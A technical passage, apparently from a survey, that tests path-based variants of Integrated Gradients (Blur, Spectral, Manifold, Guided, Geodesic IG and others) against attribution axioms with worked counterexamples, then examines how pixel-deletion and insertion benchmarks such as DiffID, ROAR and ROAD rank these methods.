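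## Curved and model-dependent paths, checked against the axioms

Many variants of IG keep the baseline and replace the straight line. Their designers object that the straight line collects large gradients from pixels that seem irrelevant and passes through images unlike any in the training data. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, prove that the path matters only when features interact. A variant with the same endpoints as IG can therefore differ from it only in how it divides the effects of interactions.

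The complaint about noise concerns the flat stretch of the path, where gradients stay large although the score hardly changes. In an example from *Guided Integrated Gradients*, gradients at different points on the straight line were similar, so their contributions to a background pixel added up instead of cancelling. Whether this is noise is a matter of judgement, because the integral is correct for the straight line and the network may respond to the background.

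In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) object that the straight path passes through unfamiliar images. They assume that natural images lie near a curved surface in the space of all possible images, and that a straight line between two of them leaves this surface. For example, the image halfway between two photographs looks like a double exposure. Ward and colleagues still favor the straight line over the Shapley value, whose corner paths usually stray further from the data. They recommend the straight line when no more meaningful path is available.

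### Blur IG

Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually removes the blur. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) introduced it in *Attribution in Scale and Space*. If $L(\alpha)$ is the photograph after a Gaussian blur of strength $\alpha$, the attribution of pixel $i$ is

$$A_i = \int_{\alpha_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial F(L(\alpha))}{\partial L_i}\,\frac{\partial L_i(\alpha)}{\partial \alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

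The second factor is proportional to the difference between a pixel and its immediate surroundings in the blurred image. A pixel therefore gains credit at the blur levels where it stands out and the network responds to it. These levels also show how much detail the network needs. In one comparison, most of the credit for "steel arch bridge" accrued as the blur width fell from 6 to 3, and most of the credit for "maltese dog" accrued below 3.

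Xu and colleagues justify the path with an axiom about images called causality, which says that more blur must never make a bright spot brighter or a dark spot darker. Darkening an image towards black violates this because dark spots get darker, and mixing in noise can create new spots. Gaussian blur is the only blur that satisfies causality along with three technical conditions.

The Blur IG path has to start from some blurred copy of the image, so choosing $\alpha_{\max}$ means choosing a baseline, although "Attribution in Scale and Space" says the method needs none.

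Completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance hold because the path depends only on the photograph. The guarantees for monotone paths do not, because a pixel can brighten and then darken again. Take a very long row of black pixels with one white pixel, $w$, and let $n$ be its neighbour:

| Width of the blur | $w$ | $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 0 |
| 1 pixel | 0.40 | 0.24 |
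| None | 1 | 0 |

For $F = w(1+n)$, Blur IG attributes about 1.15 to $w$ and −0.15 to $n$. The negative attribution to $n$ violates non-decreasing positivity, because the score never falls when either pixel brightens. The neighbour $n$ brightens while $w$ is still dim and darkens while $w$ is bright, so its negative contribution outweighs its positive one.

The same row shows two more failures:

- *Sensitivity(a).* For $F = w(1 - 6.8n)$, almost all the credit goes to $n$ and almost none to $w$, the only pixel that differs between the two ends of the path.
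- *Symmetry preservation.* Let $p$ be a black pixel ten places from $w$, and let $F = w(1+n+p)$. Although $n$ and $p$ are interchangeable and both start and end at black, $n$ gets −0.15 and $p$ gets −0.002.

Xu and colleagues set symmetry aside because it ignores where pixels are in the image. They appeal to Friedman's theorem, which they take to say that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance. The corrected theorem requires non-decreasing positivity, which Blur IG violates. Blur IG also violates affine scale invariance, because blurring averages neighbouring pixels. Changing the units of a single pixel therefore changes the path, although rescaling a whole colour channel does not.

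### Spectral IG

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* also goes from coarse to fine, but uses singular value decomposition (SVD) instead of blur. SVD writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a column of numbers $u_k$ and a row of numbers $v_k^\top$, multiplied by a strength $\sigma_k$. The method works on each colour channel separately:

1. Subtract the baseline from the photograph and decompose the difference into $\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, strongest pattern first.
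2. Start at the baseline and fade the patterns in, using
$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_k \phi_k(\alpha)\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top.$$
3. Let each $\phi_k$ rise steadily from 0 to 1 over a stretch of length $\omega$, which starts at $(1-\omega)(1-\sigma_k/\sigma_1)$. Weaker patterns start later.
4. Add up each pixel's gradient times its change, as in any path method.

With $\omega = 1$, all patterns fade in together and the path is the straight line. The paper uses $\omega = 0.4$. It justifies the order with a theorem that the strongest $k$ patterns approximate the difference at least as well as any other $k$. The paper acknowledges that this theorem concerns the images on the path and does not make the attributions more faithful to the network.

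A two-by-two-pixel image with three white pixels shows what happens to individual pixels. The baseline is black, and the second pattern starts when the first is complete.

| Pixel | Baseline | After the first pattern | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left, $a$ | 0 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Top right, $b$ | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Bottom left, $c$ | 0 | 0.72 | 1 |
| Bottom right, $d$ | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

The top left pixel becomes brighter than white, and the black pixel turns grey before it returns to black. For $F = b(1+d)$, the black pixel gets an attribution of −0.22 even though the score never falls when a pixel brightens, so non-decreasing positivity fails. For $F = ab$, $a$ gets 0.28 and $b$ gets 0.72 even though the two pixels are interchangeable and equally bright, so symmetry preservation fails too. With $\omega = 0.4$, the two patterns overlap slightly, but the attributions are the same to two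 decimal places.

The paper states that the method preserves IG's "full axiomatic guarantees". This is true of completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, because the path does not depend on the model. Sensitivity(a) also holds, because if only one pixel differs from the baseline, the difference is a single pattern and no other pixel moves. But the paper's symmetry proposition is about rotating or reflecting the whole image. If doing so never changes the network's score, then rotating or reflecting both the photograph and the baseline rotates or reflects the map in the same way. The 2017 axiom is about swapping two individual pixels, and the method violates it in the $ab$ example. Affine scale invariance fails for single pixels, because changing one pixel's units alters the patterns.

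### Paths kept near the data

Manifold IG keeps the path near the training data with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder turns such a code back into an image. Zaher and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Train a VAE on the image dataset.
2. Pass all the images through it, and train the classifier on the reconstructions.
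3. Find the latent codes of the baseline and the input.
4. Among the curves that join the two codes, look for the one along which the decoded image changes least in total. Such a shortest path is called a geodesic.
5. Decode the points on this curve and integrate the classifier's gradient along the resulting images.

The path depends on the data and the VAE but not on the classifier's scores, so linearity, dummy and implementation invariance hold when the VAE is fixed. Completeness holds for the two decoded images at the ends of the path. If a reconstruction differs from the original photograph, the attributions account for the reconstruction's score, not the photograph's. This is a particular problem with a black baseline, because a VAE trained on photographs of pets or flowers may not reproduce a black image well.

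Realistic intermediate images also require some pixel values to reverse direction. Suppose every training image shows one bright spot on a black background, and the spot is on the left in the baseline and on the right in the input. The straight line fades one spot out and the other in, so the halfway image has two dim spots, unlike any training image. A path near the data would move the spot across the image. With three pixels, it could go from $(1,0,0)$ to $(0,1,0)$ to $(0,0,1)$. For $F = x_3(1+x_2)$, this path gives attributions of $(0, -0.5, 1.5)$, whereas IG gives $(0,0,1)$. The middle pixel is black in both the baseline and the input, and brightening it never lowers the score, but it gets a negative attribution because it darkens while the right pixel brightens.

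Training a better VAE would not easily avoid this. Objects in photographs differ in position and shape, so some pixels will change and then change back along a realistic path from one photograph to another. Non-decreasing positivity, sensitivity(a) and symmetry preservation can therefore fail. Affine scale invariance can also fail, because "least change" depends on the units used for each pixel.

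### Paths through distributions

Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, object that IG can be sensitive to a function's behavior far from the input. In a two-dimensional test, they kept the input fixed and moved a bump in the function around the origin. IG's attributions changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the input, even though the bump was never near the input. Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces each image on the path with a distribution of noisy images. This weakened the effect but did not remove it.

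Each pixel value is a Gaussian random variable with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$. At the start of the path, every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1, in the network's normalised units. At the end, the means equal the photograph's pixel values, and the standard deviations are 0.25 in the main experiments. The method divides the change in the average score $G = \mathbb{E}[F(z)]$ among the pixels, crediting each pixel for the changes in both its mean and its standard deviation.

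For Gaussian noise, this is an average of ordinary path methods. Draw a noise image $\varepsilon$ once and keep it. As the distribution narrows, the noisy image $z = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$ follows a path from $\varepsilon$ to the photograph plus $0.25\varepsilon$. By the chain rule, a pixel's credit in Reveal-IG is the average of its path attributions over all draws:

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(z(t))}{\partial z_i}\,z_i'(t)\,dt\right].$$

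If the mean and standard deviation both change at a constant rate, each of these paths is a straight line. Reveal-IG is then IG between two noisy images, averaged over the noise.

In the running example, $F = x_1x_2^2$ with input $(1,1)$, this version gives about $(0.77, 0.29)$, compared with IG's $(1/3, 2/3)$ from a baseline of zeros. The first feature gets more because noise in $x_2$ makes the average of $x_2^2$ positive even when the mean of $x_2$ is 0. The second feature loses credit as that noise shrinks. The total is 1.0625 rather than the input's score of 1 because some noise remains at the end of the path. Murphy and Shrestha therefore claim completeness only for the expected score.

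Linearity, dummy and implementation invariance hold. If all the paths are straight lines, the other axioms hold in the averaged forms given earlier for random baselines, with the average score of the noisy photographs in place of $F(x)$. Affine scale invariance requires converting the noise along with the pixels. If the mean and the standard deviation follow different schedules, a pixel's value can reverse direction along the path on some draws, and the guarantees for monotone paths no longer apply.

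### Guided IG

*Guided Integrated Gradients* chooses its path by looking at the model. The aim is to avoid moving a pixel while the score is very sensitive to it. Finding the best such path would require knowing the network's output everywhere, so Guided IG decides one step at a time:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their values in the photograph, select the 10% with the smallest derivatives in absolute size.
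3. Move only these pixels towards the photograph. Each step covers a fixed share of the total brightness difference, so if the selected pixels arrive early, select more.
4. Credit each pixel with its derivative times the distance it moved.
5. Compute a new gradient and repeat until every pixel has arrived.

The method relies on a pixel's derivative having fallen by the time the pixel moves, because postponing the pixel does not by itself reduce its credit. The steps for one photograph also have to run in sequence, since each depends on the gradient at the previous step.

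The path can stray far from the straight line. With $N$ features, it can be up to $\sqrt{N}$ times as long, a factor of 388 for Inception's 150,528 inputs. Zaher and colleagues warn that it may enter regions where adversarial images lie. To keep the path closer to the line, "Guided Integrated Gradients" makes it pass through anchors, which are evenly spaced points on the line, and suggests 20 of them by default.

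Every pixel moves only towards its final value, so the path is monotone, and completeness, dummy, sensitivity(a) and non-decreasing positivity all hold. The paper derives sensitivity(a) from completeness. This repeats the faulty inference from 2017, but the conclusion is correct because the path is monotone. Implementation invariance also holds because the path depends on the model only through its gradient.

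Guided IG preserves symmetry because interchangeable pixels with equal values have equal derivatives and so move together. But a small change to the function can shift all the attribution to one pixel. For $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, Guided IG gives $(1/2, 1/2)$. Adding $0.001x_2$ changes the result to $(0, 1.001)$, and adding $0.001x_1$ instead changes it to $(1.001, 0)$.

### Why looking at the model breaks linearity

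The paper leaves open whether Guided IG satisfies additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of models. A simplified rule is enough to show that it does not: move the feature with the smaller initial gradient first, and then the other. Let the baseline be $(0,0)$, the input $(1,1)$, and

$$F = x_1x_2 + x_2, \qquad G = x_1x_2 + 2x_1.$$

| Model | Gradient at the baseline | Moves first | Attributions | Total |
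|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ | (0, 1) | $x_1$ | (0, 2) | 2 |
| $G$ | (2, 0) | $x_2$ | (3, 0) | 3 |
| $F + G$ | (2, 1) | $x_2$ | (4, 1) | 5 |

Linearity requires the attributions of $F + G$ to be $(0,2) + (3,0) = (3,2)$, but the rule gives $(4,1)$ because $F$ and $F + G$ have different paths. Completeness holds in all three rows.

Guided IG recomputes the gradient along the path, but it gives the same attributions here if it moves one feature at a time, because in each row the feature that moves first keeps the smaller derivative until it reaches its final value.

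Anchors reduce the discrepancy without removing it. With $K$ anchors, the attributions of $F + G$ are

$$\left(3 + \frac{1}{K+1},\; 2 - \frac{1}{K+1}\right),$$

while those of $F$ and $G$ still sum to $(3,2)$. Twenty anchors give $(3.05, 1.95)$. In practice, the Guided IG map for the average logit of two networks is in general not the average of their maps.

Comparing gradients across features also breaks affine scale invariance. Measuring $x_1$ in a unit a quarter as large raises its input value to 4 and lowers its initial derivative in $F + G$ from 2 to 0.5. Now $x_1$ moves first, and the attributions change from $(4,1)$ to $(2,3)$. Rescaling all features by the same factor leaves the order unchanged.

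### Geodesic IG

Geodesic IG, by Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, also adapts the path to the model. It looks for a geodesic, as Manifold IG does, but measures length by changes in the score instead of changes in the image:

$$\text{length}(\gamma) = \int_0^1 \bigl|\nabla F(\gamma(t)) \cdot \gamma'(t)\bigr|\,dt.$$

Salek and Enguehard conclude that the shortest path avoids regions with large gradients. But the formula adds up only the rises and falls of the score, so a path is as short as possible whenever the score moves from its first value to its last without reversing, however steep the function is along the way. In the running example, the straight line and both corner paths have length 1, so all three are geodesics, although their attributions differ. They acknowledge that geodesics are not unique where the gradient is zero,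 but the problem is not limited to those regions, because a move at right angles to the gradient always has zero length.

The paper also proposes a new axiom, No-Cancellation Completeness, which requires

$$\sum_i |A_i| = |F(x) - F(x')|.$$

Its purpose is to rule out large positive and negative attributions that cancel in the total. Salek and Enguehard state a theorem that a path satisfies this axiom exactly when it is a geodesic. Simple linear models contradict both directions:

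- For $F = 2x_1 - x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the score rises steadily along the straight line, which is therefore a geodesic. The attributions are $(2,-1)$. Their absolute values sum to 3, but the score changes by only 1.
- For $F = x_1 + x_2$ between the same points, take a path that continues along the diagonal to $(2,2)$ and then comes back to $(1,1)$. The attributions are $(1,1)$, so the axiom holds, but the path is three times as long as necessary.

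The proof assumes that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient, which is not true for this measure of length. It also assumes that if an integral is positive, the quantity inside it never changes sign.

The first example counts against the new axiom itself. Completeness, dummy and linearity leave $(2,-1)$ as the only possible attribution for $2x_1 - x_2$, so no method can satisfy all four axioms. When one object in a photograph supports the predicted class and another counts against it, an attribution map should be able to show both.

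For photographs, the method starts from the straight line and uses an optimiser that shifts its points away from large gradients but penalises moving them too far. The objective as printed has the wrong sign and would pull the path towards large gradients, contrary to the text. The optimiser can also move the ends of the path slightly away from the baseline and the photograph, so completeness may hold only approximately. Salek and Enguehard describe these paths as heuristic approximations to geodesics.

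The Geodesic IG paper claims that the method keeps all the axioms of IG. Completeness, dummy and implementation invariance follow if the endpoints are exact and the path depends only on the function, but linearity does not. In the example with $F$ and $G$, the scores never fall when a feature rises, so all the corner paths used there are geodesics and the definition allows the same violation of linearity. Symmetry preservation can also fail, because either corner path is a geodesic for $x_1x_2$.

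In one of the paper's photographs, IG with a black baseline gives almost no credit to black aircraft, while Geodesic IG highlights them. With this baseline, a path method can credit a black pixel only if the path moves the pixel away from black and then back. This detour lets Geodesic IG highlight the aircraft, but it also takes the method outside the class of monotone path methods.

### Which variants the characterization theorems cover

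In their July 2026 taxonomy, Sarpong and Commey treat the path as one of five choices that define an attribution method, along with the value function, the reference, the perturbation distribution and the conservation rule. They list IG, Guided IG and Blur IG as methods that depend on the choice of path. The theorems require a finer division, by whether the path depends on the model and whether any pixel's value reverses direction along the path.

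In the table, "can fail" means the definition does not guarantee the property. The entries for Reveal-IG hold for constant rates of change and use the averaged forms of the axioms.

| Method | Completeness | Linearity | Dummy | Sensitivity(a) | Symmetry preservation | Affine scale invariance | Monotone path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Blur IG | yes, from the blurred copy | yes | yes | can fail | can fail | can fail | no |
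| Spectral IG | yes | yes | yes | yes | can fail | can fail | no |
| Manifold IG | for the decoded images | yes | yes | can fail | can fail | can fail | no |
| Reveal-IG | for average scores | yes | yes | yes | yes | if the noise is converted too | yes, for each noise draw |
| Guided IG | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Geodesic IG | yes, with exact endpoints | can fail | yes | can fail | can fail | can fail | no |

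Lundstrom and colleagues' corrected theorem covers averages of monotone paths that are the same for every model. The paths of Blur IG, Spectral IG and Manifold IG do not depend on the classifier's scores, but they are not monotone in general. Guided IG's paths are monotone but depend on the model. Geodesic IG meets neither condition. When Reveal-IG uses constant rates, the theorem applies to each noise draw, because each draw is IG between two fixed images.

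The theorem that singles out IG among monotone path methods supports only the straight-line path, not any of the curved ones. A variant can still give the same attributions as IG on particular images. For example, Spectral IG follows the straight line when the difference between the photograph and the baseline consists of a single SVD pattern.

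## Experiments that delete or insert pixels

No uniqueness theorem supports the curved paths, so their designers argue mainly from experiments. The most common experiment removes pixels in order of their attributions and records how the classifier's score changes. If a map ranks the pixels well, the score should fall quickly as the top-ranked pixels are removed. "Removing" a pixel means replacing it with another value, called the fill here. Many papers also call this value a baseline, but it is part of the test, not the attribution method.

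### Areas under a curve

The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed, highest attribution first. The insertion score is the area under the curve as pixels are added in the same order to an image that contains only fill. *Learn to Rank* (2026) explains that a good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose a photograph of a bird is divided into four equal patches, with attributions of 0.4 for the head, 0.3 for the wing, 0.1 for the branch and 0 for the sky. The network gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 for the whole photograph and 0.1 when fill replaces all four patches.

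| Number of patches removed or inserted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability during deletion | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability during insertion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Each step covers a quarter of the image. By the trapezoidal rule, which counts the two end values at half weight, the deletion score is

$$\tfrac14\,(0.45 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.325.$$

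The same calculation gives an insertion score of 0.675. Many papers report the insertion score minus the deletion score, which is 0.35 here. Reversing the order of the patches swaps the two scores, so the difference becomes −0.35. A random order gives a difference of about zero on average.

Both scores depend only on the order of the attributions. If the head had an attribution of 100 and the sky −5, nothing in the table would change. A method can therefore violate completeness badly and still get a perfect score, so these tests cannot show whether a method satisfies that axiom.

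Scores for different networks are also hard to compare. Suppose an image has three patches, head, wing and sky, which are removed in that order. If the network needs both the head and the wing, the deletion score is 0.17. If either is enough, the score is 0.5, because the network's output doesn't drop until the wing is removed too. The order is the best possible one in both cases. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) adds that the curves of two networks are comparable only if their probabilities are calibrated alike, so it normalises the areas.

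### Sensitivity-n

Sensitivity-n tests the size of the attributions as well as their order. It requires that, for every set of $n$ pixels, their attributions add up to the drop in score when those pixels are removed together. If $n$ is the total number of pixels and removed pixels take their baseline values, this requirement is completeness.

The bird example satisfies the condition for every $n$ because each patch contributes independently of the others. For instance, removing the head and the wing lowers the probability by 0.7, which is 0.4 + 0.3. *Sum-of-Parts* showed that for a product such as $x_1x_2$, no attribution can satisfy the condition for both $n = 1$ and $n = 2$. In practice, researchers therefore draw random sets of $n$ pixels and report the correlation between the summed attributions and the drops in probability. The correlation does not depend on the overall scale of the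 attributions, so doubling all of them does not change the result.

### DiffID

Yang and colleagues proposed DiffID, short for the difference between the insertion and deletion games, in the same paper as Local Path Integration (LPI). For a fraction $\delta$ of the pixels, Yang and colleagues define

$$\psi(x, \delta) = F\bigl(\mathrm{Ins}(x, 1-\delta)\bigr) - F\bigl(\mathrm{Del}(x, \delta)\bigr).$$

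The first image shows only the top $1-\delta$ of the pixels and the second lacks the top $\delta$, so both show the same number of pixels. (The paper describes the second image as lacking the *least* important pixels, but then the two images would be identical and the difference always zero.) In the bird example with $\delta = 1/2$, the first image shows the head and wing and scores 0.8, and the second shows the branch and sky and scores 0.2. The area under this curve is 0.35, the same as insertion minus deletion.

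Subtracting one score from the other is meant to cancel the effect of half-covering the photographs, which makes both images unlike anything in the training data. The effect cancels if it lowers both scores by the same amount, but if it halves both scores, it also halves the difference. It may also depend on the shape of the covered region, which differs between the two images. Yang and colleagues concede that the metric is not free of the problem. They fill removed pixels with a mean value instead of black, because scattered black pixels create sharp edges to which a network may respond.

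### Retraining after removal

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", tests a network that was trained on images with pixels removed, so such images are familiar to it. The researcher covers the most highly attributed pixels in every image of the dataset with a fill value, trains a new network from scratch on the modified images and measures its accuracy. The new network has learned that the fill carries no information, so a loss of accuracy should mean that the removed pixels were informative.

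Yang and colleagues object that retraining changes the model, whereas an attribution should explain the original one. Suppose a network recognises birds by their beaks alone, although their wings would do just as well. A correct map highlights the beak. A network retrained on images without beaks learns to use the wings, and its accuracy hardly falls, so the correct map scores badly. A map that marked both beak and wing would score better, despite being wrong about the original network.

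The outline of the removed pixels can also reveal the class. If a map covers exactly the bird, removing those pixels leaves a grey bird-shaped hole, which the retrained network can learn to classify as a bird. A related test, ROAD, reduces this leakage without retraining. It replaces each removed pixel with a noisy average of its surroundings, which blurs the outline.

### Akhtar and Jalwana's method

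The 2023 study by Akhtar and Jalwana is a good case to follow in full because it changes both the baseline and the integration, and includes an ablation, a test that puts one of the old parts back. Their method differs from IG in three ways:

1. *The baseline.* They search for an image $x'$ whose logits match those of the photograph, while every pixel differs from its value in the photograph by at least a set amount. The match is meant to keep the baseline in the same linear piece as the photograph. The minimum difference gives each pixel some distance to travel, so no pixel gets zero merely because it has the baseline's colour.
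2. *The path points.* IG uses the gradient at every point on the straight line. Akhtar and Jalwana filter the points by the sign and the size of the gradient, and leave out those that fail. The filter is supposed to bring the calculation closer to the game-theoretic idea of a feature that goes from absent to present.
3. *Averaging.* They repeat the calculation for three baselines and take the average.

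They tested the method on 2,500 ImageNet photographs with 150 steps per path. For ResNet-50, the results were as follows, with higher scores being better:

| Integration | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (IG) | Noise | 0.2997 |
| Ordinary (IG) | Black | 0.3711 |
| Filtered | Black | 0.3809 |
| Expected Gradients | Training images | 0.4004 |
| Ordinary (IG) | Average colour | 0.4653 |
| Filtered | Matched logits, three baselines | 0.5311 |

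The new method beats standard IG by 0.16. The ablation in the third row applies the filter to paths from a black image, where it adds only 0.0098, about 6% of the total gain. The other 0.1502 comes from replacing the black image with the matched baselines, though the filter may contribute more when combined with them.

The three rows for ordinary IG all use the same formula and a straight-line path, yet their scores span 0.1656, slightly more than the gap between standard IG and the new method. The new method's gain is 0.16 over IG from black, but only 0.0658 over IG from the average colour.

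Akhtar and Jalwana report consistent gains over the methods they compare, but do not claim the best results in the field. *UNI* (2024) cites their paper when it says that the best baseline varies with the task, the model and the image, and calls the baseline problem largely unsolved. If the best baseline does vary by image, a user cannot tell from an average over 2,500 photographs which baseline suits a particular photograph.

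### What happens to the axioms

The new method loses most of what the axioms guarantee for IG. Akhtar and Jalwana discuss the axioms in their paper's supplement, but the discussion below is inferred from the definitions of the baseline and the filter.

Because the input and baseline have nearly the same logits, completeness makes the exact attributions of a logit sum to almost zero. For example, if $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$ and the input is $(0.5, 0.5)$, the baseline $(0.2, 0.8)$ has the same score and gives attributions of $(0.3, -0.3)$, although both pixels support the class equally. The baseline $(0.8, 0.2)$ reverses the signs, and averaging over the two baselines gives zero for both pixels, so a viewer cannot read these attributions as parts of the score.

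The filter removes the guarantee that the attributions sum to the total change in score. If the score rises by 1 along the path and then falls by 0.5, the attributions should sum to 0.5, but a filter that leaves out the falling stretch would make them sum to 1. IG users therefore can no longer choose the number of steps by checking this sum.

Sensitivity(a) never applies, because it requires the photograph and the baseline to differ in only one feature, and here every pixel has to differ. Linearity fails in general because both the baseline and the filter depend on the model. Dummy still holds, since a pixel that doesn't affect the function's output has a gradient of zero at every point, whether or not the filter keeps it.

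None of this shows that the maps are bad. *Soft Local Completeness* (Haddad, Barkan and colleagues, 2025) argues that completeness over the whole image is not enough to make attributions faithful, and instead encourages it within smaller regions. The rule that credits everything to the top left pixel supports the first point, because it satisfies completeness without being faithful. But a user who chose path attribution for its axioms does not get them from this method, and the pixel-removal score cannot reveal this because it uses only the order of the pixels.

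### Scores of other path methods

Yang and colleagues tested LPI on all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. The table gives their insertion and deletion scores and the difference calculated from them.

| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | Difference | ResNet-34 insertion | ResNet-34 deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.356 | −0.001 |
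| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.204 | 0.214 | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.312 |
| IG | 0.425 | 0.222 | 0.203 | 0.489 | 0.425 | 0.064 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.263 | 0.526 | 0.259 | 0.267 |
| AGI | 0.484 | 0.184 | 0.300 | 0.531 | 0.278 | 0.253 |
| LPI | 0.487 | 0.175 | 0.312 | 0.547 | 0.257 | 0.290 |

They conclude that LPI consistently outperforms the other methods. It does on VGG-16, but on ResNet-34 the plain gradient has a much lower deletion score and a larger difference than LPI, at least in the printed figures. IG's deletion score on ResNet-34, 0.425, is worse than that of a random order, but it may be a copying error because it is identical to IG's insertion score on VGG-16. IG also had only 20 steps, to match the computation of the other methods. Judging by the errors Swain and Singhi measured on Inception-v3, that may be far too few for an accurate integral.

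*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) makes a wider comparison that includes SAMP, a method that searches for a path that concentrates the attribution on few pixels. The table gives the ImageNet results for three networks, first with DiffID and then with the corresponding difference under ROAD. Higher is better for both.

| Method | ResNet18, DiffID | VGG16, DiffID | InceptionV3, DiffID | ResNet18, ROAD | VGG16, ROAD | InceptionV3, ROAD |
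|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 | 0.108 | 0.159 | 0.153 |
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.213 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 | 0.150 | 0.194 | 0.212 |
| AGI | 0.164 | 0.226 | 0.217 | 0.113 | 0.171 | 0.189 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 | 0.176 | 0.196 | 0.256 |
| SAMP | 0.288 | 0.281 | 0.309 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.187 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 | 0.252 | 0.277 | 0.303 |
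| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.310 |

Spectral IG and Blur IG lead in every column, which is decent evidence that their ranking of pixels does not depend on one particular fill. SAMP is well ahead of IG with DiffID but behind IG with ROAD on all three networks, even though the photographs contain the same evidence in both tests. One possible reason is that SAMP builds its path by removing and inserting influential pixels, which closely resembles DiffID.

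The ranking of the methods also changes with the dataset. With ResNet18 on photographs of flowers, AGI's DiffID score is 0.014, against 0.177 for IG, but AGI is slightly ahead of IG on ImageNet. Spectral IG ranks first in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and network. With ResNet18, it ranks below Blur IG on pets and below SAMP on flowers.

Spectral IG's result depends heavily on two settings. The first is the overlap parameter, which controls how many patterns fade in at the same time. On ImageNet with ResNet18, raising the overlap from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the score from 0.342 to 0.230. The second is whether the method explains the network's probability or its logit. Using the logit lowered DiffID in all nine combinations, by 0.129 on average. The Spectral IG paper attributes this to less stable gradients. But the test tracks the network's confidence, so attributions of the probability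 may have an advantage simply because they explain the quantity being measured.

The paper also reports ROAR results on CIFAR-10. After half of the pixels were removed in the order given by Spectral IG, the retrained networks were about 30% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. The accuracy was higher for every other method tested.

### Path or baseline?

In the table of eight methods, IG starts from an image of zeros and Blur IG from a blurred photograph, so the comparison between them mixes the effect of the path with that of the baseline. A separate experiment with ResNet18 and 500 photographs helps to pull the two apart. It gives three methods the same choice of baselines:

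| Method | Zero image | Average colour | Blurred photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Spectral IG leads IG by 0.189 when the paths start from a zero image, but by only 0.010 when they start from a blurred one. When they start from the average colour, Guided IG is slightly ahead of both. IG follows a straight line, yet from a blurred photograph it scores 0.304, close to Blur IG's 0.312 in the larger comparison. So most of Blur IG's advantage over standard IG on this network probably comes from where the path starts rather than the route it takes.

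Akhtar and Jalwana's ablation had a similar result. A curved path helps when the baseline is poor, and the Spectral IG paper reasonably presents low sensitivity to the baseline as a strength. But a user who already runs IG could get most of the improvement by changing only the baseline image, while keeping the straight path and the theorems about it.

### How the fill favours some methods

For a linear model, one can work out which method wins. Let $F(x) = w \cdot x + c$, and let the test replace a removed pixel with the value $b_i$. Removing pixel $i$ lowers the score by

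$$w_i\,(x_i - b_i),$$

which is exactly the attribution from IG with baseline $b$. The area under the deletion curve is smallest when the largest drops come first. IG with the fill as its baseline therefore gets the best possible deletion score, and for the same reason the best insertion score.

A linear version of the dark bird against a bright sky shows the effect. Let $F = 0.4\,x_1 + 0.6\,(1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ is the brightness of the sky and $x_2$ that of the bird, and let the photograph be $(1, 0)$. IG from black gives $(0.4, 0)$ and ranks the sky first. IG from white gives $(0, 0.6)$ and ranks the bird first. Their deletion scores, for which lower is better, are:

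| Fill | IG from black | IG from white |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| White | 0.85 | 0.55 |

Each version gets the better score when the test uses its own colour. The network and the photograph are the same in all four cells, so the table doesn't show which map explains the network better.

*Back to the Baseline* proves a result of this kind for linear models. With a fill of zero, the best methods are IG, gradient times input, and two methods that measure the effect of covering parts of the image. With added random noise, the paper lists the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it as the best. But the noise in that proof is never negative, so adding it to a pixel with a positive weight raises the score, and the opposite order gives the lowest deletion score. The stated result holds if one subtracts the noise. Whether the noise is added or subtracted, the best order depends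 only on the weights and not on the pixel values, so the best method changes with the fill.

The bias is harder to calculate for a deep network, but it affects how attribution methods rank. The same paper tested more than 15 methods on over 2,000 photographs with ResNet50 and found that their ranking by deletion score changed greatly with the fill. The fills included single colours, noise, local averages and images that kept only some of the photograph's frequencies.

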